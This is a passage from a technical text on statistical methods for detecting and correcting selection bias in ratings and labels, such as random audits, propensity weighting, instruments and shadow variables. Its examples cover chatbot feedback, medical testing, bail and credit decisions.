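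The most direct test is to get verdicts on a random sample of all items, whether or not anyone selected them for rating. Suppose the thousand answers were instead 100,000, and the log contained 800 positive and 2,000 negative ratings. The developer draws 400 answers at random and has them all labelled. About 320 will be good, which gives an estimate of 80%, plus or minus 4 points. Chance can't explain the gap between this and the logged 29%, so the rated answers are not a representative sample.

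This test assumes that the draw is random and that nearly every sampled answer is labelled. A few missing labels matter little when the difference is this large. If 40 answers remain unlabelled and 288 of the other 360 are good, the share of good answers in the whole sample must be between 72% and 82%.

The auditors also have to apply the same standard as the users. Paid annotators might approve 80% of randomly chosen answers because they are more lenient. To check this, the developer can mix in some answers that users rated, without telling the annotators which ones. If the annotators approve 29% of the rated answers and 80% of the random ones, leniency can't explain the difference.

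Rejecting the 29% doesn't show that a user's verdict affects whether they rate an answer. Users might mostly rate answers on topics where the system does badly, with satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to respond within each topic. To check this, the developer would have to compare the audit with the log topic by topic. If 400 answers are spread evenly over 18 topics, each topic has about 22 answers and a margin of error of about 17 points. That is enough to detect a 51-point gap within a topic, but not a 10-point gap.

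Testing a model on more of the selected data can't replace an audit. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients who underwent cardiac catheterisation, to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. Among such patients, the models had an AUC of 0.74–0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Among patients who had not been catheterised, the models' AUC for predicting a major cardiovascular event within 30 days was 0.38–0.48, so patients with higher scores tended to have lower risk.

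One explanation is that doctors use information the models don't have. When a patient's ECG is reassuring, doctors order a test mainly if other signs are alarming, so among tested patients a reassuring ECG can be associated with disease. In a simulation, this reversed the ranking of untested patients even for a model that was exactly right about the tested ones.

The two AUC ranges are for different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients needed a stent. Cardiovascular events are an imperfect substitute, since they have other causes and many missed cases never lead to an event. But another model, trained to detect blocked arteries that leave clear signs on an ECG, reached an AUC of 0.71 on the same untested patients and outcome. So the substitute outcome was predictable from an ECG, which makes selection a more convincing explanation for the reversal.

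A random audit is much less informative about rare failures. Suppose the system gives dangerous instructions in one of every 10,000 answers. A random audit of 400 answers would find no such failure 96% of the time. With 95% confidence, finding none would rule out only rates above about 0.75%, which is 75 times the true rate. The developer would have to label about 30,000 random answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and roughly 100,000 to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from a rate of two in 10,000.

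The audit also can't show what share of these failures users report. If users have reported 50 dangerous answers out of a million, there might be 100 in total or 500. An audit of 400 answers would find none 96% of the time if there were 100, and 82% if there were 500.

### Asking the users who stayed silent

A developer who wants users' own ratings can contact a random sample of those who didn't rate their answer. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), a paper on health records, explains that the initial data can't be used to test whether data are missing at random (MAR), but that such a follow-up sample can in principle be used to test this, under further assumptions.

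In the scaled-up example, 97,200 users gave no rating, and 81% of them were satisfied. If silence were unrelated to satisfaction, only 29% of them would be satisfied. If all 400 users in a random sample replied, their answers would easily distinguish 81% from 29%.

But people who ignored the rating buttons may also ignore the follow-up. Suppose 5% of the satisfied users in the sample reply and 50% of the dissatisfied ones. The developer then receives about 16 positive and 37 negative replies, or 31% positive. This appears to confirm the log only because the selection ratio was 0.1 both times. The developer therefore needs a response rate close to 100%, or some reason to believe that whether users reply is unrelated to their satisfaction. Users must also give the verdict they would have given at the time, which is doubtful if they discovered a mistake later.

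*Double sampling for informatively missing data* warns that the usual standard errors are invalid if an analyst uses the follow-up to test MAR and, only if the data pass, chooses an estimator that relies on it. Those standard errors leave out the uncertainty in the choice of estimator.

### Randomising the request for a rating

An app can also ask a random half of its users for a rating. Both halves receive equally good answers on average, so if responding is unrelated to satisfaction, the share of positive ratings should be the same in both. The table shows what might happen with 50,000 answers in each half, 80% of them good.

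| | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 1% | 10% | 1,400 | 29% |
| Request that mainly persuades satisfied users | 10% | 30% | 7,000 | 57% |
| Request that triples both response rates | 3% | 30% | 4,200 | 29% |

The difference between 29% and 57% would show that ratings depend on satisfaction, without anyone having to label an unrated answer. But if a request triples both response rates, the selection ratio stays at 0.1 and the developer would find no difference. Equal shares are therefore weak evidence that selection is harmless.

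Economists call a random nudge like this an instrument. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, list three conditions for a valid one, which carry over to rating requests:

- It changes who gets a label.
- Given the recorded features, it is unrelated to the true label and to anything hidden that affects it.
- It doesn't affect the recorded label in any way except by determining whether there is one.

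Random assignment guarantees the second condition at the moment of assignment. But an annoying pop-up could lead people to give a good answer a bad rating, and then the shares would differ even if everyone responded. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the request short and showing it only after the user has read the answer. Even a valid instrument isn't enough to determine the true share of good answers, which would require another, much stronger condition.

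### Selectors who differ in strictness

Sometimes people decide which cases get a label, and some of them are stricter than others. The standard example is bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether the defendant commits another crime before trial, but if the judge refuses bail, nobody can know what would have happened. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of cases to judges as an instrument, since a defendant detained by one judge might have been assigned to a more lenient one.

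Chatbot developers could use moderators in the same way. Suppose two moderators each receive 1,000 random conversations, 800 good and 200 bad, and decide which to send to experts for review. The first sends 40 good and 100 bad ones, so the experts approve 29%. The second sends 320 good and 180 bad ones, and the experts approve 64%. If the moderators had chosen without regard to quality, the experts would have approved about 80% in both cases. Even a developer who doesn't know the true figure can detect a problem from the difference between 29% and 64%.

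This works only if the moderators receive comparable conversations (one of them shouldn't handle all the complaints, for example) and the experts' verdicts don't depend on who sent a conversation. If the moderators select by topic, the developer should compare them within topics, as with the audit. As with the rating request, two moderators who share a bias can produce the same approval rate.

Differences in strictness can't help with cases that every selector rejects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) mentions defendants who are ineligible for release, such as some of those arrested for murder in New Hampshire. Ineligible defendants will never appear in the data on released defendants, whichever judge hears the case. Conversations in a language that no moderator reads would be missing from the data in the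 same way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the selectors' decision as the true label when almost all the selectors agree. They tried this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children reported to a child-maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. One model predicted the workers' decisions. Another, trained only on investigated cases, predicted whether the child would later be placed outside the home. If the models disagree about cases that workers would confidently dismiss, one of the models must be wrong.

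On the real data, the two models largely agreed about such cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues also created a partly artificial version of the data in which every case that workers would probably dismiss was harmless. In that version, the model trained on investigated cases did badly on dismissed ones, and evaluating it only on investigated cases didn't reveal this. Comparing the two models can expose a disagreement, but siding with the call workers requires trusting them. If they all share a misconception, treating their decisions as labels builds it into the training data.

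### Warning signs

Some patterns, most commonly uneven response rates across topics, are good reasons to run one of these tests but can't replace it. Uneven rates make the ratings as a whole unrepresentative, but as with the coding answers and poems earlier, they needn't bias the share of good answers within a topic. The bias can also be severe when response rates are equal across topics. If 80% of answers were good in every topic and users behaved as in the original example, they would rate 2.8% of the answers in each topic, and only 29% of those rated answers would be good.

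Another warning sign is a change in raters' verdicts as they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, an audit proposal dated September 2026, suggests that stressful working conditions may lead raters to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. It proposes checking whether labels drift with time on task or after many distressing prompts, and whether different raters' labels shift at the same time. The paper reports no results yet.

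Drift may occur because raters get tired, understand the instructions better with practice, or receive harder prompts later in a shift. They may also start skipping close comparisons, which changes the submitted verdicts even if the raters' opinions stay the same. According to the proposal, its indirect measures of stress can't identify the cause, and drift would count as evidence for the hypothesis only if it remained after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

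A developer can narrow down the causes by giving raters items in random order and recording every item they skip. If the mix of items is the same throughout the shift and nobody skips any, a change in the labels must come from a change in the raters' judgements. The test wouldn't show whether the early or the late judgements are better.

Drift and chance variation are also easy to confuse. The proposal gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where shared conditions produce a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group. Together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. If each rater gave one verdict on an evenly split question, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for 1,000 independent raters.

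Stable labels don't rule out bias, because raters who favour validating responses throughout every shift will show no drift. A reward model trained on their labels could also predict their held-out labels accurately, so testing it on those labels would not reveal the bias, as the proposal points out.

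## Correcting for selection, and bounding what cannot be corrected

If a developer knows how likely each item was to receive a verdict, they can correct for selection bias by weighting the verdicts accordingly. If they know less, they need further assumptions to get a single answer. Without any assumptions, they can only work out a range of possible answers.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

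Suppose verdicts are missing at random (MAR) given the features x, and every kind of item has some chance of receiving one. Write e(x) for the propensity, the probability that an item with features x receives a verdict. Inverse propensity weighting estimates the average verdict over all n items as

(1/n) · Σ sᵢyᵢ / e(xᵢ).

If one in 20 items of some kind receives a verdict, each of those verdicts counts 20 times, so on average they represent all the items of that kind.

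In the earlier example with experts, cheap annotators liked 800 of 1,000 answers. The developer sent experts 5% of the liked answers and 50% of the rest. The experts approved 36 of the liked answers they saw and 30 of the others. Weighting gives 36/0.05 + 30/0.5 = 780, the number the experts would have approved if they had judged all 1,000.

Applying the same method to the rating log of the thousand answers requires separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. With the example's stated rates of 1% and 10%, dividing the 8 positive ratings by 0.01 gives 800 and dividing the 20 negative ones by 0.10 gives 200, so the estimate is 80% positive. A real operator sees only that 2.8% of all users responded. Dividing both counts by 0.028 gives 286 and 714, which is still 29% positive.

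The same caution applies to simulations in which weighting succeeds. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a model whose predicted probabilities were exactly right and whose AUC was 0.84. The AUC among labelled cases fell to 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to be labelled and rose to 0.91 when easy cases were more likely to be labelled, though in both simulations the predicted probabilities still matched the observed frequencies. When the chance of a label depended on the outcome itself, the AUC stayed at 0.84 but the probabilities no longer matched. Weighting corrected all these errors because the researchers had set the selection probabilities themselves, including those that depended on the outcome.

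### From clicks to language models

Researchers on search engines and recommender systems have long used such weights. The thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a standard model in which users click a result only if they examine it and find it relevant, and the chance that they examine it depends only on its position. If users always examine the top result but examine the tenth only 10% of the time, a click on the tenth result counts ten times as much as a click on the top one.

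When someone doesn't click a result, as when they don't copy an answer, the reason is unclear. The two networks in ImplicitRM were interchangeable because satisfaction and activity could both depend on the text in any way. The click model avoids this problem by assuming that whether a user examines a result depends only on its position. If the same result appears in two positions, the ratio of its click rates then equals the ratio of the two examination probabilities. This method fails if the ranking never varies.

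A language model can help estimate position bias by finding results of similar relevance in different positions. In *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), GPT-4o-mini scored the relevance of search results on the travel site Viator. The method assumes that, among results with the same score, relevance doesn't depend on position. The estimated examination curves looked similar for results rated excellent, good and fair. This supports the assumption, but the check would miss an error shared by all three groups. The researchers couldn't test results with scores below 41 because the site rarely shows them.

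Recommender systems often estimate an item's propensity from the number of people who have interacted with it. This number also reflects how much people like the item, so weights based on it can penalise items for being well liked. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the usual formula suppresses popular items too strongly and can produce propensities above 1, which are not valid probabilities. It proposes an S-shaped curve that stays below 1 but still estimates propensity from popularity.

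### Two chances to be right

Another way to fill the gaps is to predict the missing verdicts. Let m(x) be a model's prediction of the average verdict on items with features x. A doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions for all items and uses the recorded verdicts to correct them:

(1/n) · Σ [m(xᵢ) + sᵢ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ)].

Let μ(x) be the true average verdict and π(x) the true propensity. An item with features x then contributes m + π(μ − m)/e on average, which differs from μ by

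(m − μ) · (1 − π/e).

This is the error in the predictions times the relative error in the propensities, so it is zero if either component is correct. The table shows the estimator applied to the experts' verdicts, for which the right answer is 78%.

| Predicted approval | Assumed chance of expert review | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% if liked, 30% if disliked (correct) | 14% for all (wrong) | 78% |
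| 60% for all (wrong) | 5% if liked, 50% if disliked (correct) | 78% |
| 60% for all (wrong) | 14% for all (wrong) | 47% |

With both components wrong, the estimate is the same as the raw average of the experts' verdicts.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) applies this principle to language models and describes the weighted term as correcting bias in the predictions. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), the current policy writes new answers, and a preference model predicts how they would fare in comparisons. The method then adds the preference model's errors on recorded comparisons, weighted by how much likelier the current policy is than the reference policy to write the recorded answer. It limits these weights to a fixed range, which makes training more stable but introduces some bias. The weights correct for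 which answers the reference policy wrote, but not for raters who submit only some of their verdicts.

Double robustness does not help with the rating log either. A model trained on the log predicts 29% approval, the estimated propensity is 2.8%, and the combined estimate is 29%. Both components are wrong because they rely on MAR.

Adjustment worked better in an evaluation that satisfied MAR by design. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removed human annotations of messages, with a probability that depended on the preceding conversation. Adjusting for the conversation brought the estimates of average quality, humour and toxicity closer to the truth. The test doesn't show how well the adjustment would work if annotators skipped messages because of the verdict they would have given.

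### Rare selection and unstable estimates

Large weights make an estimate less precise. By a common rule of thumb from the statistician Leslie Kish, the number of equally weighted observations that a weighted sample is equivalent to is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. The experts' 140 verdicts each have a weight of 20 or 2, so they are equivalent to about 61 equally weighted verdicts. If the developer had sent experts only 0.5% of the liked answers, there would be 104 verdicts, four of them with weights of 200, and the sample would be equivalent to only about six.

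Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that decisions based on thresholds often cause this problem. If doctors test almost everyone with certain symptoms and almost nobody without them, the few tested patients without symptoms get very large weights. If all propensities lie between η and 1 − η, the variance of these estimators can grow in proportion to 1/(η(1 − η)), so a minimum propensity of 1% allows about nine times as much variance as one of 10%. Chang and Wiens instead propose estimating labels for untested patients and updating those labels along with the model. Their method still can't learn about patients who had no chance of being tested.

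### Heckman's selection model

If the verdict itself affects who responds, a developer needs some assumption about how. In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed a model that links the two through the normal distribution. Suppose a user's score is μ + u, and the user reports it if c + v is positive. Here c is a general willingness to respond, and u and v vary between users and follow a joint normal distribution. If v has variance 1 and d is the covariance of u and v, then

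average reported score = μ + d · φ(c)/Φ(c),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(c) is the response rate. The fraction, called the inverse Mills ratio, is 2.06 when 5% of users respond, 0.80 when 50% do, and close to zero when nearly everyone does.

Suppose an app asks a random half of its users for a score. Half of those users respond, and their average score is 3.60. Of the users who aren't asked, 5% respond, and their average score is 2.97. This gives two equations, μ + 0.80d = 3.60 and μ + 2.06d = 2.97, so d is −0.5 and μ, the average over all users, is 4.0.

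With the request, we can see how the average changes as response rises from 5% to 50%, and the model extrapolates to 100%. If the remaining users' scores don't follow the normal curve, the estimate of 4.0 is wrong, and we can't detect this from the two averages because the equations always have a solution. Without the request, or something else that changes whether users respond but not their opinions, the estimate depends even more on the assumed curve. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, warn that even assuming a normal outcome and a logistic response curve doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

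### What an instrument adds

The random request in the previous section's example is an instrument, and it is informative even without assuming the normal distribution. The 50,000 users who received no request gave 400 positive and 1,000 negative ratings, while the 50,000 who received one gave 4,000 and 3,000. If the request deterred nobody from responding, it brought in 3,600 extra positive ratings and 2,000 extra negative ones, so 64% of the users it persuaded to respond were satisfied.

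To apply this figure to everyone, the developer has to assume that the request adds the same number of percentage points to both groups' response rates. In the example, it adds 9 points for satisfied users and 20 for dissatisfied ones, so the estimate of 64% is well below the true 80%. It is still much closer than the 29% from unprompted ratings, but a developer couldn't have known that in advance.

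### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is roughly the reverse of an instrument, which affects who responds but not the verdict. A shadow variable is related to the verdict, but among items with the same verdict and features it is unrelated to who responds. Miao and colleagues give the example of a survey of children's mental health in which some teachers' assessments were missing, but every child had a parent's report. The parent's view is related to the teacher's, but it probably doesn't affect whether a teacher with a given opinion returns the form.

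For a chatbot, an AI judge that assesses every answer could play this role. Take 100,000 answers with the usual response rates, so that users rate 800 of the 80,000 good answers and 2,000 of the 20,000 bad ones. The judge approves 78% of all answers. Among those that users rated, it approves 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. If these two rates also hold for unrated answers, the share p of good answers must satisfy

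0.90p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.78,

so p = (0.78 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 80%. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because the rated answers show how often it makes each kind of mistake. Miao and colleagues explain the yes-or-no case by counting, since there are five unknown probabilities and five independent equations.

This estimate assumes that the judge has the same error rates on rated and unrated answers. Suppose dissatisfied users mostly rate answers with obvious faults, which the judge also detects. The judge might then approve only 10% of the rated bad answers, and the formula would give 85%. According to *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021), one generally can't test this assumption from the observed data without making another untestable assumption.

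A judge whose opinion is barely related to the users' causes a different problem. If it approves 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the formula divides by the difference, 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in its overall approval rate shifts the estimate by ten percentage points. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, simulated this for a continuous outcome, where ignoring the selection caused an error of 0.50. The table shows the median error.

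| Strength of the shadow variable | Observations | Ignoring selection | Basic correction | Stabilised correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With a weak shadow variable and few observations, the basic correction did worse than no correction, and it gave no warning. A third method, based on inverse weights, failed to produce an answer in about a quarter of such runs, which at least alerts the analyst. Bücker also computed intervals for how strongly the outcome affected selection, using a method that stays reliable when the shadow variable is weak. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but in the weakest case only 2% of them were bounded.

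### When the selector uses everything

Bücker also re-examined a study he had co-authored on credit data from a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, so it knew only whether those 4,000 customers repaid. The study used the number of months at the current address as a shadow variable because it hardly predicted acceptance, but it hardly predicted default either. The best estimate was that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for good risks as for bad ones, but the data were consistent with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

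None of the other 12 characteristics was suitable either, and Bücker proves why. If a lender accepts applicants by the score that best predicts default, any characteristic that improves the score also affects acceptance, which disqualifies it as a shadow variable. In a simulation, a characteristic that the lender used only partly was no better. A suitable characteristic had to predict default in a way that the lender's type of score couldn't represent at all.

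This matters for filters that keep answers with high scores from a reward model. Any feature that helps the reward model predict quality affects which answers the filter keeps, so the developer can't use that feature to correct for the filter. The developer needs a judgement based on something the filter couldn't use. Users who decide whether to click a button aren't trying to predict quality, so an AI judge may work better as a shadow variable for their ratings.

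Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, tested this idea on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, and language models playing customers decided which ratings to leave. A yes-or-no AI judgement can't determine the distribution of five possible ratings, so the method finds the range of average ratings that fit the data. This range had a mean width of 0.23 points with AI judgements, compared with 2.05 without them. Its midpoint was off by 0.06 points.

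The most useful judgements came from asking a neutral auditor a narrow question, such as whether the customer's problem was solved. When the prompt described a particular customer, the judgements also reflected traits that affect whether people respond. These results are promising, but the customers were simulated and about half of them left ratings. With real response rates of a few percent, the results would depend far more on the judge making the same errors on rated and unrated conversations.

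### Ranges instead of answers

If nothing else is available, the developer can still calculate the range of possible values for the share of good answers. For the thousand answers, as found earlier, it runs from 0.8% if all 972 unrated answers are bad to 98% if they are all good. In general, the range runs from P(y = 1, s = 1) to P(y = 1, s = 1) + P(s = 0). Its width is the share of items without a verdict, so collecting more ratings at the same response rate doesn't narrow it. Chen and colleagues show that on a scale from 1 to M, the range for the average is M − 1 times as wide.

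Even a rough idea of who responds helps much more. Suppose dissatisfied users are k times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating. If p is the share of good answers and a is the response rate of satisfied users, the expected ratio of positive to negative ratings is pa/((1 − p)ka). Setting this equal to 8/20 and cancelling a gives

p/(1 − p) = 8k/20, so p = 8k/(8k + 20).

| k | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
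|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good answers | 29% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

This sensitivity analysis shows how the conclusion depends on an assumption that the data can't settle. A developer who is confident that k is between 5 and 20 can say that 67–89% of answers are good. A developer who needs to know only whether most answers are good has to judge only whether k is above 2.5. The extremes of 0.8% and 98% correspond to k = 0.02 and k = 122, where everyone in one of the two groups responds.

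These figures do not account for chance variation in the ratings. Even if k were known to be exactly 10, 28 ratings would give a 95% interval from about 64% to 90%. More ratings would narrow that interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about k.

The formula also shows when a wrong correction is worse than none. If the true ratio is K and the developer assumes k, the log-odds are off by log K − log k, rather than by log K with no correction. When dissatisfied users respond more often, the correction reduces the error only if k is between 1 and K². For example, if dissatisfied users are three times as likely to respond, assuming a ratio between 1 and 9 reduces the error, but assuming 10 increases it. If both groups respond equally often, assuming 10 changes a correct estimate of 29% to 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan's priors carry the same risk.

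Even small departures from the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption can matter. Bücker examined nine effects on default that looked significant among a bank's accepted existing customers. He then allowed good applicants to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same recorded characteristics. Five of the nine estimated effects were certain to keep their sign. When he also allowed for chance, only the effect of being in the credit bureau's lowest class was certain to do so.

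### Decisions that hold whatever the missing labels are

A developer may only need to know whether another system would be better, not exactly how good the current one is. Suppose a moderation filter blocks every message of a certain kind. Reviewers have found 55% of these messages harmless and 5% harmful, and the other 40% have no label. Even if all the unlabelled messages are harmful, which is the best case for the filter, blocking is wrong 55% of the time and allowing is wrong 45% of the time. Allowing the messages therefore has an error rate at least ten percentage points lower, whatever the missing labels are.

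In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) generalise this argument to rules that affect two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each group and fairness by how similar the groups' rates of positive decisions are. They fill in every missing label with the existing rule's own decision, which makes that rule as hard to beat as possible. If another rule still does better for both groups without being less fair, it would do so whatever the missing labels were. Liu and colleagues show how to construct the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement. They assume nothing about how the labels came to be missing.

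This works only if, for at least some kinds of item, more than half have labels that contradict the existing rule. A pipeline that reviews most of its cases could meet this requirement, but a rating log with 2.8% of the verdicts never could. Under MAR and overlap, Liu and colleagues can instead use inverse propensity weights to estimate exactly which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable. They haven't yet published an application to real data.

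### Updating when the protocol is unknown

A worst-case approach can also help with a single report. The reassuring reviewer says "not false" or "not rude", and the reader doesn't know how the reviewer chooses between them when a response is fine. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game against a reviewer who tries to make the reader's predictions as bad as possible. The reader picks the probabilities that minimise the worst-case average loss.

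After "not false", the reader's best choice is to assign probability 1/3 to "fine" and 2/3 to "rude". If the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the reader's probabilities and the truth, it is 8/9 when the response is fine and 2/9 when it isn't, whichever reassurance the reviewer gives. A third of responses are fine, so the average loss is 4/9, or about 0.44, under every protocol. Naive conditioning assigns 1/2 to each remaining possibility, which gives an average loss of 0.50 under every protocol.

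For logarithmic loss, the best strategies satisfy a condition that van Ommen and colleagues call reverse CAR. It swaps the roles of reports and states in CAR, so a state must be equally probable after every report compatible with it, as "fine" is after either reassurance. For example, someone rolls a fair die and says either that the result is from 1 to 4 or that it is from 3 to 6. After the first statement, the worst-case rule gives 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each.

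The best probabilities to assign after a report can depend on the loss function. Suppose a third of responses are fine, a third false, a sixth rude and a sixth off-topic, and the reviewer says either "not false" or "neither rude nor off-topic". With logarithmic loss, "fine" should get a probability of 33% after either report. With squared loss, it should get 28% after "not false" and 38% after "neither rude nor off-topic". If every report leaves exactly two possibilities open, all loss functions that treat the possibilities alike give the same best probabilities.

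The method requires knowing how common each state is and which reports are possible, so it can't replace estimating those frequencies from a log. Someone who knows the protocol will do at least as well by conditioning in the sophisticated space instead.

### Collecting data that need less correction

Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows the propensities. A developer can avoid them by randomizing part of the selection. Corbin and colleagues studied models that advise doctors against ordering laboratory tests with predictable results. If doctors follow the advice, the easiest cases no longer have results. This made the models' measured AUC up to 20% too low, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a model that was working.

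Their solution is to withhold a random share of the alerts, for example 5%, and give the results of the tests that follow a weight of 20. In simulations based on hospital records, this recovered the true AUC. They ignored results from tests that doctors ordered despite an alert. Doctors may override an alert for reasons that aren't in the records, so using those results would require guessing how likely each override was. Withholding fewer alerts avoids more unnecessary tests but makes the estimate less precise.

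For a chatbot, the equivalent is the random audit described earlier. The developer can use it to correct the rest of the log as well as to detect selection. If 400 random labels put quality between 76% and 84%, dissatisfied users must be about 8 to 13 times as likely as satisfied ones to respond, apart from chance variation in the log. The developer can use that range to correct later ratings until the interface or the users change.

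Keeping records of failed red-team attacks and the cheap annotators' verdicts also helps. Curators who keep discarded pairs can compare models trained with and without the filter. A program that selects items can store each item's probability of being selected at the time, since later versions of the program may select differently.

Rare failures are hard to count accurately even when the propensities are known. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a dangerous answer, and a classifier flags 1,000 conversations, including 80 of those 100. The developer labels all the flagged conversations and a random 1% of the rest. Each failure in the random sample counts as 100, so the estimated total is correct on average. But 82% of the time the random sample contains no failures and the estimate is 80, and otherwise it is at least 180. Labelling 10% of the unflagged conversations would reduce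 the standard error from about 45 failures to 13, but would require 9,900 random labels instead of 990.
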